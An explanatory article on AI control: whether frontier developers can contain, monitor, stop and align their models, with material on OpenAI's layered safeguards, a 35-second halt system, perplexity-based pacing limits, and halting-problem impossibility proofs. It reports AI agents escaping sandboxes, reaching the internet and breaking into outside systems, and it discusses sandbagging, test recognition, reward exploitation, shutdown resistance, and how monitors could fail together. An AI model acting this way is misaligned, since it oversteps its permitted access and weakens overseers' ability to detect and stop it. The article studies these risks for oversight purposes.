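# Can AI developers control what they build? The dispute over their claims and how safety commitments are tested

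## What it means to say an AI system can be controlled

The control problem is the question of whether people can direct, monitor, correct and stop an AI system, including when the system would otherwise act differently. The question is older than the AI industry. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, forecast that machines would one day take over from people. Within ten years the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covers both predictions along with more recent news. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers noted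 that people had disabled certain guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that development should be slower than it could be, but should not stop.

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They generally say that they can keep their most advanced systems under human control, or that they will not build what they cannot control. Critics dispute both claims. Much of the argument is confused from the start because "control" covers several abilities, and a company can have one without the others.

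News reports add to the confusion by saying that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task. "Loss of control" is a stronger term, meaning that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. An agent that exceeds its task but stops within a minute of being told to has gone rogue in this sense, but its operators have not lost control of it.

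### Four things "control" can mean

Containment means keeping a model in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to the outside world. A developer can contain a model it does not trust at all. But a model that cannot reach email, company code or the web cannot do most of the work people want from it, so containment tends to end early. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a safety document published in November, OpenAI moves models out of isolation for its own staff before any public release. This step is known as internal deployment, and from then on a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

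Monitoring means watching what a model does and, where possible, working out why. Some models are easier to monitor than others, a quality researchers call monitorability. For example, cheating is easier to catch when a model writes out its intention to cheat in its step-by-step reasoning. Monitoring doesn't prevent anything by itself, because a person or another system has to act on what it finds.

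The third sense of control is intervening, which can mean stopping a run, withdrawing a permission, retraining the model or pulling it from service. Correcting a system requires much more than stopping it, because whoever corrects it has to understand what went wrong, but people often conflate the two.

Alignment means training a model to want what its operators want, where "want" refers to a dependable tendency in behaviour, whether or not the model has desires. An aligned model stays aligned even when isolation or monitoring fails, which is why many researchers regard alignment as the main goal. It is also the hardest kind of control to verify, because testers see only how a model behaves in the situations they thought to try and have to guess about the rest. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's position is that, given the state of research, nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm,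 so the company relies on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model and gives alignment more weight afterwards.

A single incident can be judged differently on containment, monitoring, stopping and alignment. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from its sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. So containment failed, monitoring worked, and stopping worked late. Alignment is harder to judge. The agent was doing a training task that called for search, so its behavior looks more like overreach on an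 assigned job than pursuit of its own goal. The company's defenders and critics could both describe the incident accurately, with defenders citing the prompt alert and critics citing the delay in stopping the run.

### Which systems the claim is about

The claim "We can control our models" may refer to the models a company has now or to later systems more capable than people. Evidence that a company can control its current models does not automatically apply to those later systems, for reasons that depend on what kept the current models safe.

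Sometimes a model was considered safe because it was too weak to do severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a developer's published rules for which safeguards it will require at each level of dangerous capability. In it, the company wrote that its most advanced models as of April 2025 were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, even without safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its next model might reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability and began rewriting its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* covers the change.

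Claims that rest on safeguards can last longer, but some safeguards work only while the overseer understands more than the system does. For example, a reviewer who checks a model's code for sabotage has to be able to follow the code. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its framework, where it listed resisting shutdown and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, among the abilities it wanted to study further. It also wrote that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, its current oversight practices could become insufficient, with risks to human control of the system itself. In August 2026, OpenAI argued more hopefully that better models will do most of the security work, so that safeguards improve along with the models. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether that argument holds.

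The line between the two kinds of system is not sharp, either. A system can take more actions than its overseers can review well before it becomes more intelligent than they are. As an example of how large its research set-ups can get, OpenAI has described putting 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famously hard question in mathematics, and no person reads every action of that many agents.

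### Kinds of promise, and how people check them

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to do or refrain from something for the sake of safety. These promises vary widely in what it would take to detect a violation.

Promises about process are the easiest to check. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities before deploying them, and to having an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, recommend which safeguards a model needs. Someone with access to the records could establish whether OpenAI did both, but doing both every time might still not prevent a disaster.

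The public mostly cares about promises about outcomes. OpenAI says it will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". A catastrophe would show that the company had broken its promise, but a year without one could be due to good safeguards or luck.

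Conditional promises ("we will stop if") depend on a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research show how precise these can be. A model reaches "High" when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can reach "Critical" by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI requires tighter security at High and promises to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

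That last clause is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards. Read literally, it would let OpenAI resume work once it had *specified* the safeguards, before it had built them. Elsewhere the framework requires actual safeguards during development, so OpenAI probably didn't intend the literal reading, but anyone checking the promise has to choose a reading. Someone must also decide whether a model has reached the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders may reach a different conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought in July 2026 that OpenAI's models might already have crossed one of the company's red lines.

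The framework itself is voluntary, as Fortune notes, but EU law now requires frontier developers to have such a policy. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements, according to CPO Magazine. OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. The Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control among the risks it covers (OpenAI, 2026).

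People check all this with three main instruments: evaluations, safety cases and audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence such as evaluation results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching those industries' rigour is difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. In an audit, an independent party checks the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and gives an opinion, much as a financial auditor does with accounts. Illinois, for example, now requires an annual third-party audit of developers' security safeguards.

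### A worked example: the 35-second halt

The claim "people will remain in control of AI" may turn out to be true or false, but there is no agreed test for it. It is unclear which people would have control, over which systems and for how long. It is also unclear whether control means that they approve each action or only that they could intervene if they noticed a problem. Two careful observers could therefore watch the same company for a year and disagree about whether people had remained in control.

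Control Room is OpenAI's central system for tracking the jobs running on its research computers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* claimed that the system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The claim gives a specific time limit, which runs from the decision to intervene until the output stops.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the mechanism. When a monitoring system finds a problem, it can send the offending job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. To save time, the software stores recent permissions for a short while, so a cancelled job can keep running briefly. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay towards zero. If Control Room breaks, or someone switches it off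 or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default until the service returns.

An outsider whom OpenAI let in could test this by picking research jobs at random, ordering each one to halt, and recording when its last output appeared. The tester would first need to settle when timing starts, because OpenAI's phrase is "a decision to intervene" and the tester can only time the order, which may come later. The claim sets a maximum, so a single job that ran for 50 seconds would refute it. No number of successes would prove it, but 300 random trials without a failure would suggest, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 halt in 100 exceeds the limit.

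If OpenAI passes, it will have shown that it can quickly stop a certain class of jobs when someone orders it to. That ability is useful, but it falls short of showing that "people will remain in control".

The 35-second measurement starts only when the order to halt is given. In the September incident, the alert alone took about 12 minutes. Even if a 35-second halt had followed automatically, the agent would have been online for about twelve and a half minutes. If a model behaved badly and no monitor detected it, no order would go out.

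Control also depends on how much a safeguard covers. Control Room covers frontier research jobs, while OpenAI's public products run on a separate system with its own emergency measures. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that some experts doubt any single "kill switch" would be enough, because large models run across many data centres so that no single failure brings them down, and a company may not control all of those sites. Halting a model's output also doesn't recall messages it has already sent or stop programs it has already started on someone else's machine.

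The most serious limitation of random trials is that they measure how the system handles ordinary jobs, which do not try to keep running. The 1-in-100 figure would be very weak evidence about a model that was both inclined and able to interfere with the halt. Refusing requests by default is a sensible precaution against such a model, but testing that precaution would require an adversary, perhaps another model instructed to defeat it, and the result would hold only for adversaries of about that strength. A failed trial would therefore be much more informative than a passed one, because a company that could not stop an ordinary job in the time it had promised would struggle to persuade anyone that it could stop a job that resisted.

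### The parties

Developers make the claims and usually run the first tests of them. Their critics include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, campaigners who want development slowed or stopped, and some former employees of the companies. External evaluators, who are independent of the developer, also test its models. Two of them, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on OpenAI's July breach. Governments do some testing as well. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models for three years, though its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Legislators in the US are more willing to impose requirements but disagree about who should have the power to shut down a dangerous system. One bill before Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary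 order a shutdown, and another would leave that power with the companies.

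## The developers' case that control is achievable

The companies that build frontier models argue that people can keep control of them if developers take enough care, but they disagree about what that care consists of. OpenAI points mainly to engineering, with several safeguards around each model so that one failure doesn't become a disaster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts more weight on how developers choose to train a model and when they choose to hold it back. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders added that developers should not build much more capable systems until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. This conditional claim is harder to dispute than a flat promise of control, but it depends heavily on where the stopping point lies and who can measure it.

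### OpenAI's layers, from training to release

OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth." Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this as stacking interventions to create safety through redundancy. The layers change as a model moves from research to staff use to public release.

A model may not have finished its safety training during research, so OpenAI assumes that it could misbehave and limits what it can reach. Training runs have no internet connection, and according to 日本時事新聞 a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online anyway. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it designed its network controls so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet.

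OpenAI then had its strongest models attack this containment, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that the models escaped from isolated machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The company strengthened its defences and resumed frontier training.

Trials on ordinary jobs leave out this kind of adversarial test, which showed that capable engineers had built a container with holes they didn't know about. The next model in training may well be stronger than the models that tested its container.

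Monitoring is the second layer. Small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When a classifier flags something, it passes the case to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company under commercial pressure would have reason to trim that cost, so it counts in OpenAI's favour that it pays it.

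In the August version of this system, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A run could therefore continue for an hour after the monitors flagged a problem, even if everyone followed the rules. The automatic stop and the 35-second halt that OpenAI described in November remove much of that delay, if they work.

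Alignment training is meant to reduce the need for the other layers. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It trains models to be honest about their actions and limitations, and tries to stop them exploiting flaws in the scoring. It also asks for evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

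A model must pass one review before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely and another before the public can. OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely during internal deployment, then adds protections against misuse by customers at public release. OpenAI can stop at either review, and the first comes before the model has access to company systems.

### The arithmetic of layers

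As an invented example, suppose a model attempts 10,000 harmful acts and three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, the first safeguard lets 1,000 acts through, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through 10, so together they stop 99.9 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses share one cause, which defeats all three at once. That cause lets through 5 per cent of the harmful acts, or 500. The remaining misses rarely coincide, so they let through only one or two more. In total, about fifty times as many harmful acts succeed as before.

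Testing each safeguard alone would not distinguish the two cases, because each one misses 10 per cent of attacks in both. A tester has to run the same attacks against all the safeguards together and count how often they fail at the same time.

A developer whose safeguards share a weakness gains far more from adding a different kind of safeguard than from adding another of the same kind. If a fourth safeguard has the same weakness, the 500 acts still get through. If it doesn't have that weakness and misses the usual 10 per cent, only about 50 do.

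OpenAI's layers differ in useful ways. The classifiers use a model's internal activity, the investigators use its actions and reasoning, and an offline computer limits a model whether or not anyone understands what the model is doing. But OpenAI's plan to have AI models do most of the security work could reduce this variety. If the models that build the container, test it and monitor what happens inside all come from the same family, they could miss the same problems. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could also make the alignment tests, and the reviews that rely on their results, unreliable.

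The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google and Meta, has a broader list of safeguards than OpenAI's three. Besides alignment, detection and control of access, the list includes limiting the capabilities a model acquires. A model that never acquired a dangerous skill cannot use it even if every monitor fails, so limiting capabilities is a good candidate for a safeguard with different weaknesses from the others.

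### Amodei's argument from developers' choices

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can change the odds of an AI disaster, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. In his view, whether a model helps someone build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and its testing of them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

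The premise that developers' choices affect the risks is hard to deny, since careful work is surely safer than careless work. But it doesn't establish Amodei's conclusion that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. A surgeon's skill changes the odds of every operation, and some operations remain very dangerous even with the best surgeon. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible, and critics who think nobody has shown this can accept the rest of his argument.

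One careful company does little good if a careless one builds something just as powerful. Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company pushes the rest to match it. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is believable, although the evidence is his own account, and it would work best for practices that job candidates care about and rivals can easily adopt.

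Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a company that leads has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it has also made many mistakes. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch". He has proposed legislation for this purpose.

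Amodei also promises in his essay, in parentheses, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The trigger would be a change in the company's own beliefs, and he does not tie it to any measurement.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's published approach broadly resembles OpenAI's. In an April 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, its researchers described two lines of defence against a misaligned model. They would first try to train the model to be aligned, using AI to help people judge work that is difficult to check. They would then add monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm if the training failed. The company's safety framework, revised in September 2025, also covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It extends safety-case reviews to large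 internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because the company reasons that such models can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered a narrower set of risks, concentrating on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes listed in the framework if the company could not reduce the risk. Because this promise concerns what people might do with a model, a company could keep it fully while barely addressing the risk of a model acting against its operators.

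### The conditional claim

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) becomes relative to people. They propose two principles, that the limits should exist and evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive capability threshold.

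The companies' case is strongest when it rests on the principle that developers should wait if nobody can demonstrate adequate safeguards, because that principle holds even if control is unsolved. It is also stricter than the literal wording of the pause commitment in OpenAI's 2025 framework, because a demonstration has to show that the safeguards work.

But "sufficient" is as vague here as it was in the earlier framework, and Altman and Brockman describe what the rules should be without promising to follow them alone. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle, since a limit that rises whenever a company approaches it doesn't restrain anyone. The second principle is meant to prevent that by letting the limit move only after developers have met a condition, so how much it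 would restrain them depends on how hard the condition is to meet.

Elsewhere OpenAI has addressed this trade-off more directly, writing that if it cannot meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first. To apply that rule, a developer needs a way to tell how far capabilities have grown, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one eight days before Altman and Brockman's essay.

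### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity applies to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next token. It doesn't measure the reinforcement learning that comes later.

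To calculate the number, a tester gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the loss, also called log-perplexity. In symbols, for N tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A lower number means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options.

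Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki believes that most of AI's surprising new abilities come from better compression. He thinks the other techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced. If he is right, developers could use perplexity as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which ordinary evaluations cannot provide.

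OpenAI published its own models' scores with the proposal, even though this showed competitors how its models performed. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that log-perplexity falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As the scores fell, the models gained new abilities, starting with fluent conversation and later including expert-level cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at roughly 0.68 to 0.7, and writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

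He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check a model's written reasoning. He doesn't say where the first limit should be.

That window may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

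That extrapolation is based on little data. The scores cover 13 models tested on a set of OpenAI's own code, and only the most recent models show the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

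*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki named with his own proposal, then adds others. One of his four is that scores from different companies are difficult to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first company's software divides the passage into 125 tokens, its model scores 0.80. If the second company's software divides it into 160, its model scores 0.625 and appears to have passed Pachocki's window, although it is no better than the first.

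This problem looks fixable. Testers could divide the total loss by the number of characters, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text.

Pachocki's second caveat is that a perplexity score doesn't translate into anything a safety team can act on. For example, a team can't tell from a loss of 0.72 whether a model can break into a bank. The third is that nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. The fourth, which has turned out to be the most contested, is that models also improve after pretraining.

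Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise two further difficulties. First, a company could game the measure by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. They give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some of the test text, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that at once but might miss a subtler trick. Second, they worry about "overhang". Researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and a company could use them all at once if it later broke the limit or the limit was lifted.

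They support the proposal anyway, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it, but they point out that Pachocki doesn't name one. Almost every plan to slow AI creates an overhang, which does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They would prefer a version that also limited research into better pretraining methods.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the article valuable and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He thinks that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would have to mitigate them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, overstates Kaplan's criticism by presenting the reply as a verdict that OpenAI's limit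 would not work.

His first objection is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

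OpenAI's curve supports him. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after the pretraining stage. A perplexity limit would have captured very little of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, also estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, by comparing reasoning models that anyone can download and that had the same perplexity over time. Their capability scores still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would give companies reason to concentrate on improvements that don't lower perplexity.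 Even so, halving the speed would give safety researchers a good deal of extra time.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, much as Larsen and colleagues warn. His third is the most troubling for anyone who wants a limit for the sake of control. If the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Citing Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

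Much of this applies to a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki asked for one based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests measuring a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. Lorica notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and a capability score built from benchmarks has the same problems they do. Tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring depend on the model performing as well as it can, and a model that underperformed to appear harmless would make them unreliable. A workable limit would probably need both kinds of measure, with perplexity as a check on a model that underperforms in the other tests.

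### What the developers concede

The companies are fairly open about what they have not solved. Kaplan writes that, because of "our uncertainties about alignment", developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable successors) without human oversight. In the August document on pacing, OpenAI says that keeping increasingly capable systems aligned is a challenge for the whole field, and admits that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during the incident involving Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them.

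OpenAI's leaders don't entirely agree with each other either. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman said in a November interview that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman both thought handing it over would be a "terrible idea", but they differed on the risks and safeguards.

Pachocki's concession matters most for OpenAI's layers of safeguards. He expects that as models approach the 0.68 to 0.7 window, the main current methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained. Both changes would weaken several safeguards at once, as in the second case in the arithmetic above, where a shared cause let 5 per cent of harmful acts through. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's reasoning, and its reviews rely partly on tests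 that the model may recognise. Offline containment would be less affected, but it ends when the company's staff start using the model. Pachocki therefore wants a successor to today's monitors before anyone crosses the first limit, but developers have not yet agreed on what that successor would have to do.

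## The case that control of advanced AI has not been shown

Sceptics outside the companies have worried for years, as Pachocki does, that the methods for checking alignment will weaken as models improve, and most of them draw a stronger conclusion than he does. They disagree about how bad the situation is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, think control is possible but would require systems built on different principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem since the 2000s, think control is possible in principle but that nobody is close to achieving it.

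Critics share a more modest claim, that nobody has shown control will hold for systems much more capable than people. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, yet he could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He found no proofs from the people who call it impossible, either. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would feel very relaxed about the outcome if there were 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Yudkowsky's pessimism is therefore about time and the consequences of mistakes, and a mathematical proof of impossibility would be a much stronger result.

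### The halting problem and the harm-checker

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) proves that no software could check every program for harm before it runs, even if programmers had a precise definition of harm. Such software would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The halting problem is to work out whether a given program, with a given input, eventually stops or runs for ever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can get this right in every case. If such a checker existed, someone could write a second program that gives its own code to the checker and then does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping otherwise, so the checker would be wrong either way.

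The argument about harm then takes five steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm exists. Given any program and any input, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes, with no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out an action that harms people.
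4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it never does. This works for every T and I, so Harm solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Running the suspect program in a sealed simulation doesn't help. If T has run for a year without stopping, the observer still can't tell whether it will stop tomorrow.

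Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by also assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A general method for predicting whether such a machine will do harm would have to cover every version of HaltHarm, which no method can do.

### Why a developer does not need to check every program

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, while a developer has to be right about only one and can choose which one to build. A developer doesn't need to solve the halting problem to see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and Yampolskiy himself says a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable.

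The proof also uses a very demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a controller to block a machine when it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. Without the second requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A cautious checker could return "safe", "harmful" or "can't tell", and the operator could refuse to run anything that wasn't "safe". Such a checker would reject a great many harmless programs, which would make it less useful, but it could prevent harm without solving the halting problem.

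In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers can start with components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs.

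In practice the tester would never finish, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly $10^{301}$ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that inspects each output as it appears and replaces it with a harmless default if it fails. Someone still has to define harm for the filter, a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, was already solved.

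Agents complicate this further. In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain that a language model running in a loop is not guaranteed to stop, and that a filter that approves each output does not guarantee anything about the outputs' combined effect. Capping the number of steps restores the guarantee that the model will halt. They stress that halting does not make the agent aligned, but only makes it possible for a checker to decide whether it is.

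Fox (2024) disputes another part of the original paper in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to claim that nobody could decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Rice's theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, and Fox finds that it doesn't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. The five steps above don't use Rice's theorem, so this objection doesn't affect them.

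A newer paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), tries to defend the impossibility claim. It accepts that someone might verify one fixed system, but argues that the proof no longer applies once the system modifies itself, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. It also argues that a second AI can't solve this problem, because any AI able to audit a general intelligence would itself be one and would need auditing too.

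This is the earlier theorem applied to modifications, and the earlier answer still works, which is to permit only modifications that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system restricted in this way loses some generality. He is probably right, but computability theory can't measure how much useful ability the system would lose. If the loss is small, developers should accept it.

No frontier model has a proof of safety, and for the companies' present claims that matters more than the theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), co-written by Bengio and Russell, describes what a proof would require, including a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. Engineers have met these requirements for narrow jobs such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that they can be met for a machine meant to help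 with epidemics or poverty. They also point out that people run billions of unproven programs every day without harm, so most confidence in software has never rested on proof.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

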